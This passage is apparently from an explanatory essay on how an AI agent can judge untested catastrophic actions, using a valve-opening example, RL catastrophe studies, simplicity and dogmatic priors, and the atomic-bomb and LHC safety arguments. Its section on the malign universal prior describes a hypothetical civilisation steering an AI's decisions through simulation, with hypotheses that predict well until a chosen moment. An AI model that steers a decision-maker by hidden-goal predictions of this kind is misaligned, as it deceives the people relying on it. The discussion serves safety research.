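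Some priors with traps are learnable, because the agent can first study the world safely to find out which actions are traps, as Kosoy has proposed. Optimism doesn't lead an agent to look for a safe way to learn this, since an optimistic agent treats the untested action as good and takes it.

### Learning from a disaster, then forgetting it

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents by trial and error on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. In Pong, for example, it was a catastrophe if the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

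Other agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped them from causing one. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by playing well. These agents could learn to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar, and even then the rate of catastrophes didn't seem to be falling to zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered Pong and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe while an automatic system blocked the attempts. In normal operation it made 1.2 attempts per 100 episodes. Some of these attempts could have been due to chance, since the agent chose its actions partly at random. But when the researchers removed the randomness and left learning on, the rate was 7.9 per 100. When they switched off learning as well, it was zero. The probability that the trained agent assigned to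 a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent was forgetting what it had learned and would have needed new catastrophes to learn it again.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains why an agent can relapse into catastrophes it had learned to avoid. As the agent improves, catastrophes become rare in its neural network's training data, and the network forgets how to recognise them. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent forgets it along with the experience. Lipton and colleagues add a second network that learns to predict danger from a permanent store of states that came shortly before past catastrophes. This can prevent a relapse, but the store starts out empty, so the agent still has to cause catastrophes to fill it.

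Saunders and colleagues had a person block an agent's catastrophic actions for about four and a half hours, then trained a classifier to take over. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In the third game, Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but an early version failed when the agent found a way to die in a corner of the screen that the classifier didn't recognise as dangerous. The method also needs enough examples of attempted catastrophes. The researchers estimated that if the Pong agent had been careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of human labour.

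These results come from small, old systems that did not build a model of their world. Better training may fix the forgetting, but a learner that relies only on the results of its own actions still has to try a catastrophic action before it can learn to avoid it.

### Practising in a simulator

If an agent must cause disasters to learn about them, it might cause them in simulation, where they do no harm. Waymo (2026), which operates self-driving cars, already generates simulated scenes of events that its cars could almost never record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Waymo can train its cars for these events without endangering anyone.

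Whether this answers the objection depends on where the simulator gets its rules. A simulator can produce disasters its makers didn't think of, so the usual complaint that it contains only the ones they did is a little too strong. For example, if engineers program in well-tested laws of fluid flow, a simulated valve may cause a pressure surge that none of them foresaw. But that surge follows from laws they already knew, and the simulator can't supply knowledge they lacked. If the safe world and the disaster world differ in some unknown chemical reaction, the engineers must either choose one reaction or sample from both according to their beliefs, so even a million simulated openings of the valve will only reflect the beliefs they started with.

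*Real-DRL* (2025) notes that "unknown unknowns", such as those that arise in freezing rain, are hard to simulate and often have too little historical data to model. *SPiDR* (2025) warns that policies trained in simulation can violate safety limits in the real world, which matters most when a policy must be safe the first time it is used there. Saunders and colleagues were also doubtful about tasks involving people, because it is hard to simulate how people would change their strategy in response to an AI system.

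Many newer simulators learn their rules from recorded data, which may contain few failures or none. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Singh trained simulators on 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls, trained walking policies inside them, and then ran the policies in a conventional physics model. The policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. Training had led them into situations far from the recorded data, where the simulator's errors happened to favour them. The study covers one robot and one gait, and Singh acknowledges avoidable flaws in his simulators, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

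A learned simulator can also miss failures when given the action that causes them. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot simulators, a real attempt to lift a milk carton failed, but a video model showed the carton being lifted cleanly. But *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a simulator fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still produced realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. Such failures are useful for safety only if the simulator shows them for the actions that really fail.

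Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *World Models Dream of Success* and tried to repair the problem. They also proved a small result that explains how it can arise. If the data show only one action in each situation, then for any model that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and fits the data equally well. So the data don't force a simulator to learn what a different action would do, although it may still generalise correctly from related situations.

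To repair the simulator, they take a successful robot demonstration and alter the actions, for example by making the robot release an object too early. They carry out the altered version, record what happens, and train the simulator on the results. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of 484 failed attempts that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80 to 30 per cent, while the share of successes it mistook for failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. The improvement partly carried over to two other sets of tasks, but on a third the model still did no better than chance at telling success from failure.

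For a physical robot arm moving a cup, the repair reduced the number of failed attempts that were predicted to look like successes from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. The training data for the repair included 90 failures that the robot had physically carried out. Adding only extra successes didn't produce the improvement. A laboratory can drop a cup 90 times without serious harm, but the operator would have to open the valve to get the data for correcting a simulator of the plant in this way.

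## Trust a prior that favours simple hypotheses

A Bayes-optimal operator can decide whether to open the valve without having opened it before, by comparing expected rewards under its prior. It can do this after any history, even in worlds with traps, where low regret may be impossible.

A Bayesian learner's answer is only as good as its prior. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual view among Bayesians, that rationality requires consistent beliefs and consistent updating but no particular starting point. Followers of Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964, think they can say which starting point to use. Every learner has to favour some hypotheses over others, because the data alone never single one out. A preference for short descriptions seems the least arbitrary choice, because it doesn't depend on the subject and scientists already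 use a version of it, Occam's razor.

The resulting prior also comes with a strong guarantee. If the true world has a prior weight of w, the agent gives any series of observations at least w times its true probability, which is also the basis of on-policy convergence. Now score each prediction by its *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. Over any length of time,

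agent's total loss − total loss of a predictor that knows the true world ≤ −log₂ w.

If the true world has a 100-bit description and a weight of 2^−100, the agent's total loss is at most 100 bits more than if it had known the true world, even on an endless sequence.

### What a disaster clause costs

A simplicity prior gives a world-model a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight.

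Suppose a program for the disaster world is a program for the safe world plus one clause, "if the valve has been opened, the reward is 0 from then on". If the clause takes 10 bits, the disaster world has 1/1,024 of the safe world's weight. Routine work never changes this ratio, so p is still about 0.001 when the owners unlock the valve. Opening it is then worth 0.899, and the operator opens it.

Even a much shorter clause would be enough. The operator breaks even when the safe world is eight times as probable as the disaster world, and 8 is 2³, so any clause longer than three bits makes opening the better choice. In general, the clause must be longer than

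log₂(loss in the disaster world / gain in the safe world).

If opening the valve could raise the reward only from 0.8 to 0.8001, the loss would be 8,000 times the gain, and the clause would have to be longer than about 13 bits to justify opening it. With a 10-bit clause, the operator would leave the valve shut. A simplicity prior can therefore lead to caution when there is little to gain.

The prior also handles the infinitely many twin worlds that differ from the true one only after some untried event. A twin in which disaster strikes only if the operator opens the valve at one particular step out of a million needs about 20 more bits to specify the step. Its weight is roughly a billionth of the safe world's. The weights of all such twins add up to a finite total.

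The prior also penalises paradise twins, because a clause that predicts a reward of 1 after the valve opens takes about 10 bits. Including it raises the value of opening only from 0.8991 to 0.8992, so paradise is too improbable to make the agent explore endlessly.

### When the disaster is the simpler hypothesis

The 10-bit penalty for disaster assumes that the safe outcome follows from a law the learner already needs to explain its data, and that disaster is an exception to it. But the safe outcome can also be the exception. A person who has never jumped off a cliff has seen many other things fall. A program that includes gravity already predicts a deadly fall, and it needs an extra clause to make the jump harmless. If that clause takes 10 bits, the chance of surviving the jump is about one in a thousand. If the valve separates two liquids that have exploded whenever laboratories mixed them,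 the simplest hypothesis likewise predicts an explosion in the plant.

A third possibility is that no law in the learner's data covers the valve. The operator has seen a thousand routine steps at a reward of 0.8, and the simplest program for that history gives a reward of 0.8 whatever the operator does. Programs for the safe world and the disaster world both need a clause about the valve, so describing the trigger adds the same length to each. They differ only in how they describe what happens next, and "0 forever" may well be shorter than "0.9 forever, with the gauges behaving as they would at a higher flow".

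Suppose that both clauses take 10 bits. The three worlds then have weights in the ratio 1,024 to 1 to 1, and opening the valve is worth

(1,024 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0) / 1,026 ≈ 0.7993.

Routine work is worth 0.8, so the operator leaves the valve shut. The world where the valve does nothing has nearly all the probability, but it doesn't affect the choice, because both options are worth the same there. The operator should open the valve only if the safe world is more than eight times as probable as the disastrous one.

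So a simplicity prior favours hypotheses that continue the laws the learner has already found, whether they imply safety or danger. It can clearly support a belief about the valve only if one of those laws applies to the valve.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why this matters by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

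"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to us because we define it using a date. Goodman added a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem more complicated to them.

The same trick works with the valve. Suppose a language calls a plant "worken" if it works until someone opens the valve and is broken afterwards, and "broking" if it is broken until then and works afterwards. In this language, "the plant is always worken" describes the disaster world, and the safe world needs the longer description "worken until someone opens the valve, then broking". If the extra clause takes 10 bits, the probability of disaster is 0.999, compared with 0.001 in ordinary language.

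The standard mathematical reply is the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other through a translator, so switching languages changes the length of a description by at most the length of the translator. This constant hardly matters for a long record of data. A 1,000-bit translator adds only 0.1 per cent to a million-bit description.

Sterkenburg warns that the constant is "not innocuous". The difference per symbol between two fixed languages shrinks to zero as the data grow, but if we first fix what we want to describe and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like. The valve is the second kind of case, because the question about it stays the same size as the history grows, and a difference of a few bits can reverse the answer.

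A good reply to the "worken" example is that a visitor can see whether a plant is working without asking about the history of its valve, but would have to ask to tell whether it is worken. Words like "worken" would also make most other laws longer. These are sensible reasons to distrust languages built on such words, but they rely on what we know about plants, laws and observers, so the prior depends on subject matter more than its defenders hoped.

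The guarantee about log loss doesn't settle the choice of language either. Its proof requires only that the prior give the true world positive weight. Countless priors do, including many with no obvious connection to simplicity. Sterkenburg concludes that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation of why these predictors succeed.

### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter show how much damage a bad choice of language can do. They take any policy that a program can compute, such as "never open the valve", and call it π. They also take an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which averages over all computable worlds and gives each some positive weight. Then they construct a world ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The *dogmatic prior* combines the two:

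ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. The weights may add up to less than 1, because only their ratio matters. Since ξ is part of the mixture, ξ′ also gives every computable world a positive weight and counts as a universal prior.

While the agent follows π, both parts give every outcome the same probability. Their shares of the agent's belief therefore stay at

1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ,

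however long the history becomes. Any departure from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its overall value is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the shares are 0.909 and 0.091. Departing from π is worth at most 0.091, and the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

An operator with this prior never opens the valve while routine work yields 0.8, and still wouldn't if it yielded only 0.11. A dogmatic prior can just as easily make the operator reckless. Suppose π is "open the valve at once" and ξ alone gives the disaster world a probability of 85 per cent. Opening the valve is then worth 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, while leaving it shut is worth at most 0.091, so the operator opens it because it expects leaving it shut to be even worse.

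The dogmatic language is fairly close to the original one. With ε = 0.1, a program written in the original language needs at most four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. The translation in the other direction is longer because it has to describe π, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy comes as close as we like to the highest possible expected reward under some universal prior. Calling a policy Bayes-optimal therefore rules out very little until someone specifies the prior. They also consider *Pareto optimality*: a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. When all computable worlds are allowed, every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each policy there is a world where it gets high reward and its rivals get low reward.

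The choice of language matters much more for action than for prediction. A predictor with a bad prior makes extra errors, but each new observation exposes them and shifts weight to better hypotheses. On a deterministic computable sequence, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, which is harmless if the predictor has unlimited time to recover. But a dogmatic agent never makes the observation that would count against ν, because ν's false predictions all concern actions that the agent avoids. A single error may also put the agent in a trap, so even one may be more than the operator can accept.

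Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic language as unnatural and hope that their results will help researchers find a natural one. One idea is to allow only languages with short translators to and from a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by letting all universal machines simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution over them, but he found that none exists.

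An agent called BayesExp removes the dependence on the prior by exploring more than its prior recommends. It meets the weak version of asymptotic optimality whatever language it uses. But to achieve this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which brings back the risk that the prior was supposed to manage.

The dogmatic prior is deliberately adversarial, and nobody would choose it by accident. But a shift of three bits in the prior is enough to change the operator's mind, and a shift that small can happen without an adversary.

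### Simple hypotheses that predict well until it matters

The disaster clause makes a program longer because the program has to specify when the disaster happens. An argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests how a hypothesis could avoid this extra length. According to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, he proposed in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign".

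Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, explains the idea with two imaginary universes. In one, Predictoria, an agent uses the universal prior to make important decisions. The straightforward hypothesis about its data contains the laws and starting conditions of Predictoria, plus the location of the agent's sensor. The location may take many bits to specify, because the prior does not inherently favour data from a robot's camera over data from the inside of a star.

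Adversaria is another universe with simple laws, where life evolves and produces a civilisation that wants to influence decisions in other universes. The civilisation simulates many decision makers, including the agent in Predictoria, and shows each of them exactly what they would see in reality. Just after an important decision, it changes what happens next. The rival hypothesis contains Adversaria's laws and starting conditions, plus the location of one simulation. Specifying this location may take less information than specifying the agent's location in Predictoria, because the civilisation simulates only decision makers and leaves out things like the insides of stars.

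Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hypothesis needs 200 bits for its laws and starting conditions. If locating the sensor takes another 150 bits and locating the simulation takes 145, the rival hypothesis has 32 times the weight of the straightforward one. The rival fits all the data so far, and it needs no separate clause about the valve because the civilisation decides when to interfere. If the agent fears that the civilisation will punish it for opening the valve, or for leaving it shut, that fear lets the civilisation influence a world it never touches.

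Wyeth at first thought that this couldn't be an attack, because if the prior correctly implies that the agent is probably in a simulation, the agent should take that seriously. He changed his mind in part because the universal prior doesn't include our knowledge that a predictor in our universe is part of that universe and runs on a physical machine. The prior therefore assigns a low probability to the data coming from a machine that makes predictions. This mistake favours the hypothesis about Adversaria.

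Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for huge numbers of simulations. Its civilisation must care a great deal about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals that have the same plan. The simulation hypothesis also loses weight over time, because it must specify when the interference happens and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. The agent should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation, but this may take many years, and the agent is most likely to suspect a simulation at important moments.

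*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that the civilisation must understand the agent's prior well enough to control it, using less computing power than the agent needs to use that prior, and that it is unclear why this would be possible. According to a reply to the post, such gaps in computing power are very common because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. On this view, a malign hypothesis only needs to run a more efficient prediction algorithm than the one that contains it.

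The exchange most relevant to the valve is in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter suggests a prior restricted to programs of limited length and running time. This prior is computable, and its total error still exceeds that of any efficient predictor on the list by at most the length of that predictor's program. Another replies that this limit on error doesn't rule out a hypothesis with goals of its own. Such a hypothesis could predict well until a moment of its choosing, then make one false prediction. It could also make false predictions only about actions that the agent is unlikely to choose, and these would never count as errors.

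The second reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on Adversaria. A limit on total error covers only predictions that the agent gets to check, so it doesn't rule out a hypothesis that is wrong about the valve, whether because of a plot in another universe or an ordinary mistake.

### The best action may be too hard to compute

An agent with a good prior still has to work out how to act on it. When there are no traps and the prior is an explicit list of small worlds, *posterior sampling* is an efficient way to do this. The agent draws a world-model at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that model were true, then updates its beliefs and draws again. In the long run, this does about as well as the Bayes-optimal policy.

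Posterior sampling can fail when there are traps. The operator with p = 0.12 should leave the valve shut, but posterior sampling has an 88 per cent chance of drawing the safe world and opening the valve. If the first draw is the disaster world, the valve stays shut and there is no new evidence about it, so the chance of opening it on the next draw is still 88 per cent.

No efficient method is likely to replace it in general, because computing Bayes-optimal behaviour with traps is *NP-hard*. That is, it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Suppose an agent sets 100 switches, one after another, and can't change any of them later. Each world-model has one condition, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 8 is down, or switch 20 is up". The reward is 1 forever if the agent's settings meet the condition, and 0 forever if they don't.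 If all the world-models are equally probable, the agent's expected reward is the share of conditions that it meets. Anyone who found the best policy would therefore know whether any setting meets all the conditions, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. With 1,000 world-models, a setting that meets every condition is worth 1 and one that misses a single condition is worth 0.999, so a method that always got closer than 0.001 to the best value would still solve the puzzle. The result concerns the hardest cases, and the operator's choice takes only one line of arithmetic. But an agent that has to combine many irreversible decisions can't count on computing the Bayes-optimal policy, even with the right prior.

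A real agent also has to leave most worlds off its list. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that an agent can't fully describe a world that takes more computation than the agent has, and that the real world, which contains the agent, is such a world. In its example, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, but the coin actually gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, however much data it has seen, the agent gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run.

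The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that a longer list doesn't fully solve the problem. For any computable predictor, there is a program that always outputs a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The program follows a simple rule, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg notes that any version of Solomonoff's method that a computer can run therefore lacks the universal guarantee that made the method attractive.

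### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Most practical learners are neural networks, which seem to have a prior even though nobody writes one down for them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that map seven binary digits to one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is an estimate of the function's complexity based on file compression.

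An exponential preference this strong matters because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, so a weaker preference would still produce mostly complex functions. In one network with a weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. For simple target functions, networks with the strong preference did much better than chance, and those with the weaker preference did less well. For very complex targets, both did poorly. Since the remaining functions all fit the training data, a learner can only use its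 prior to choose between them, as with the operator's two worlds.

Newer work supports this. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a recurring finding that common network designs strongly favour structured, compressible functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that keeping a network's weights small, which is ordinary practice, acts as a very strong prior for simple algorithms. The London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026) announces a proof by Thomas Fink and colleagues about a layered system that they can solve exactly. They prove that as the system gets deeper, the probability of an output comes closer to falling exponentially with the output's complexity.

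Sterkenburg finds the result of Mingard and colleagues interesting but objects to treating it as an approximation of Solomonoff's universal prior, because any predictor favours descriptions that are short in some language. A network's language is one of many, and researchers still have to find out which situations it suits.

The experiment of Mingard and colleagues is evidence that a preference for simplicity can lead a network to the right answers on inputs it has never seen. But the experiment left out a random half of the inputs, so each of these differed by a single digit from three or four training inputs on average. The valve is more like a case in which the seventh digit is 0 in all the training data and 1 in all the inputs left out. Each input left out then differs by a single digit from only one training input, and the simplest function that fits the training data may well ignore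 the seventh digit. A network that learned this function would predict that opening the valve changes nothing, and if the valve is dangerous, the preference for simplicity will have led the network to the wrong answer.

Simple functions can also be wrong when there is some relevant data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, discuss a network that has to tell water birds from land birds. The background is an easy clue, since water birds are usually photographed near water, but it fails for a water bird on land. The researchers model the network as a learner that minimises

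length of the model + N × average misfit per example

where both are in bits and N is the number of examples. Suppose a model that uses the background takes 20 bits and has an average misfit of 0.1, while one that uses the bird's shape takes 120 bits and has no misfit. The learner uses the background until N reaches 1,000, and then switches to the shape.

More data doesn't always help, because it can justify a complicated model that relies on peculiarities of the places the data came from. In this case, a preference for simplicity protects the learner. Marty and colleagues tested both effects with images of handwritten digits, to which they added misleading colours and watermarks. The features the networks relied on changed with the amount of data, as the theory predicted.

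*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends favouring complex solutions over simple ones for hard problems, because simple solutions can be shortcuts. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution probably relies on something that holds only in the training data. The proposed method uses a small network to detect such shortcuts, on the assumption that a small network can learn little else.

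In the valve case, the safe world and the disaster world fit routine data equally well, so the second term in the formula is the same for both whatever N is. The learner therefore keeps the shorter model however many routine steps it sees, even if the longer one is true.

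## Reason from related evidence

More routine steps won't help the operator tell whether it is in the safe world or the disaster world, but it can look for evidence elsewhere. The plant's drawings may show what lies behind the valve, other plants may have valves of the same type, and a chemist can mix small samples of the two liquids in a laboratory. On this view, the operator may be able to test a belief about an action without taking it. To do so, it needs a *linking hypothesis*, which ties the action's result to something it can observe safely.

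Amodei and colleagues suggest learning about tigers by buying a book about them instead of a tiger. The book is useful only because of a linking hypothesis, that the tigers in it behave like the one for sale. A language model trained on accident reports has a lot of similar indirect evidence about catastrophes, but it may not draw the right conclusions from it.

### A small opening

Suppose the operator can open the valve by 1 per cent and shut it again without harming the plant in either world. In the disaster world, a small opening causes a pressure spike with probability 0.9. In the safe world, the probability is 0.2. The operator tries it and sees no spike. This result had a probability of 0.1 in the disaster world and 0.8 in the safe one, so the odds in favour of the safe world rise eightfold, from 9 to 1 to 72 to 1. The new probability of disaster is

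(0.10 × 0.1) / (0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.8) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4 per cent.

Unlike a routine step, the small test moves the odds, because the two worlds give its result different probabilities.

A spike would have raised the risk to one in three, and the operator would have left the valve shut. Testing first and opening the valve only if there is no spike raises the expected value from 0.81 to 0.864 (ignoring the short delay) and cuts the chance of ruin from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

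Testing first can be the better choice even if the test isn't completely safe. If a 1 per cent opening would ruin the plant with probability r in the disaster world, the value of testing first drops to 0.864 − 0.072r, which is still higher than the value of opening the valve outright as long as r is below 0.75.

A larger worry is that a trickle may behave differently from a full flow. Suppose the operator sees a 5 per cent chance that the test is uninformative, meaning that a spike has a probability of 0.2 whichever world is real. When the test is uninformative, the risk is still 10 per cent, so the overall risk after seeing no spike is about

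0.95 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 1.8 per cent.

Repeating the test doesn't remove this doubt. If spikes keep appearing in about a fifth of the tests, the disaster world that predicts frequent spikes soon loses nearly all its weight. But a disaster world in which the trickle gives no warning predicts exactly the same results as the safe world, so it keeps its weight relative to the safe world, and the risk levels off at about 0.55 per cent. This world is another twin of the true one, since both explain the history equally well, including the small openings.

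Whether 0.55 per cent is low enough depends on what the operator stands to gain. With a possible reward of 0.9, the risk is far below the break-even point, and the operator should open the valve. With a possible reward of only 0.8001, the break-even point is about 0.0125 per cent, and no number of small tests could justify opening it.

Machine learning often relies on a linking hypothesis called *covariate shift*, which states that the mix of situations may change between training and use, but the same situation still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Engineers can then give more weight to training examples whose situations will be more common in use. Amodei and colleagues point out that this works poorly unless the two mixes are close, because the weights can become enormous. There are no examples of the fully open valve to weight. Amodei and colleagues also call the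 assumption very strong and untestable, and warn that it could lead to silent failures. The operator tries to quantify that danger with the 5 per cent, which has to come from general knowledge about valves and flows.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues working on the atomic bomb that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere burned. The only direct test was to explode a bomb. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test in July 1945.

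A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air lose energy by emitting X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if the gain is greater than the loss.

The three lacked data, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that the likely reactions could yield. In one version of the calculation, they also assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that met would fuse. Even then, the energy lost was always greater than the energy gained. The ratio of loss to gain was lowest at extremely high temperatures, where it was still about 1.6. To start a reaction at those temperatures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about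 57 metres in radius. According to the report's abstract, reproduced in part in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, such a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

Well-tested physics linked the laboratory to the atmosphere, and physicists could check the weakest part of that link without detonating a bomb. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide. The nuclei fused less readily than assumed in the 1946 report, so the real safety margin was wider. The wider margin mattered because the newer hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy as the first atomic bomb.

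Assuming the worst value for each unknown quantity protects against errors in those quantities, but not against leaving out a relevant process. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and recommended further work. Wiescher and Langanke note that the three didn't consider a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction posed no danger of ignition, but the omission shows that even experts can miss a relevant process.

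The case supports reasoning from related evidence, but it doesn't support setting off the first explosion years before making the measurements that settled the question.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, raised a similar question. Some critics feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the planet. Before the collider started up, CERN, the laboratory that runs it, commissioned a safety review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth with at least as much energy.

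Cosmic rays with enough energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10^−14 times per second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, and the planet is 4.5 billion years old, which gives more than 3 × 10^22 collisions. The collider's planned programme was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly 100,000 such programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has survived about a billion. For all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10^31 programmes.

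But a cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates flies on at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products may be slow enough to stay in the Earth. So the Earth's survival is weaker evidence that the collider is safe than the number of cosmic-ray collisions suggests.

Ellis and colleagues close this gap in stages. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the charged ones. Neutral black holes might pass through the Earth, but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still observe old stars of both kinds.

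*The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that the detailed study behind this last argument, by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, relied on eight white dwarfs. That is a much narrower basis than 10^31 repetitions. Eight stars may still be enough, since even one that has outlived its predicted destruction is strong evidence if the prediction is right. But the conclusion then depends on the physics used to predict how quickly a black hole would destroy that star, and the number of cosmic rays elsewhere can't make up for a mistake in that physics.

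The white dwarfs do avoid another problem that affects any argument from the Earth's own survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. By then, an earlier American collider had been running for five years on a safety argument that overlooked this. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. People on Earth could survive and observe the destruction of a distant white dwarf, so the same selection doesn't bias the evidence from these stars.

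### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate of one in a trillion assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk. However small P(X | A) is, the second term sets a floor:

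P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) P(not A).

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the collider when he spoke at a conference in Oxford. If the argument for that figure had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw left a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the probability of disaster would be at least 10^−10, which is 10^30 times the figure he gave.

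The valve calculation has the same form. The operator argues that a small opening is informative about a full one, and this argument has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the risk returns to the operator's original prior of 10 per cent, so the overall risk can't fall below 0.5 per cent. After many tests it levels off slightly higher, at 0.55 per cent, because the results also make it slightly more likely that the argument is wrong. Related evidence therefore reduces the influence of the untested prior but doesn't remove it.

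To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious error is probably higher. Long arguments are especially prone to error. One analysis for the American collider had about 30 steps and put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

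Errors also occur in careful work with high stakes. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb released 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

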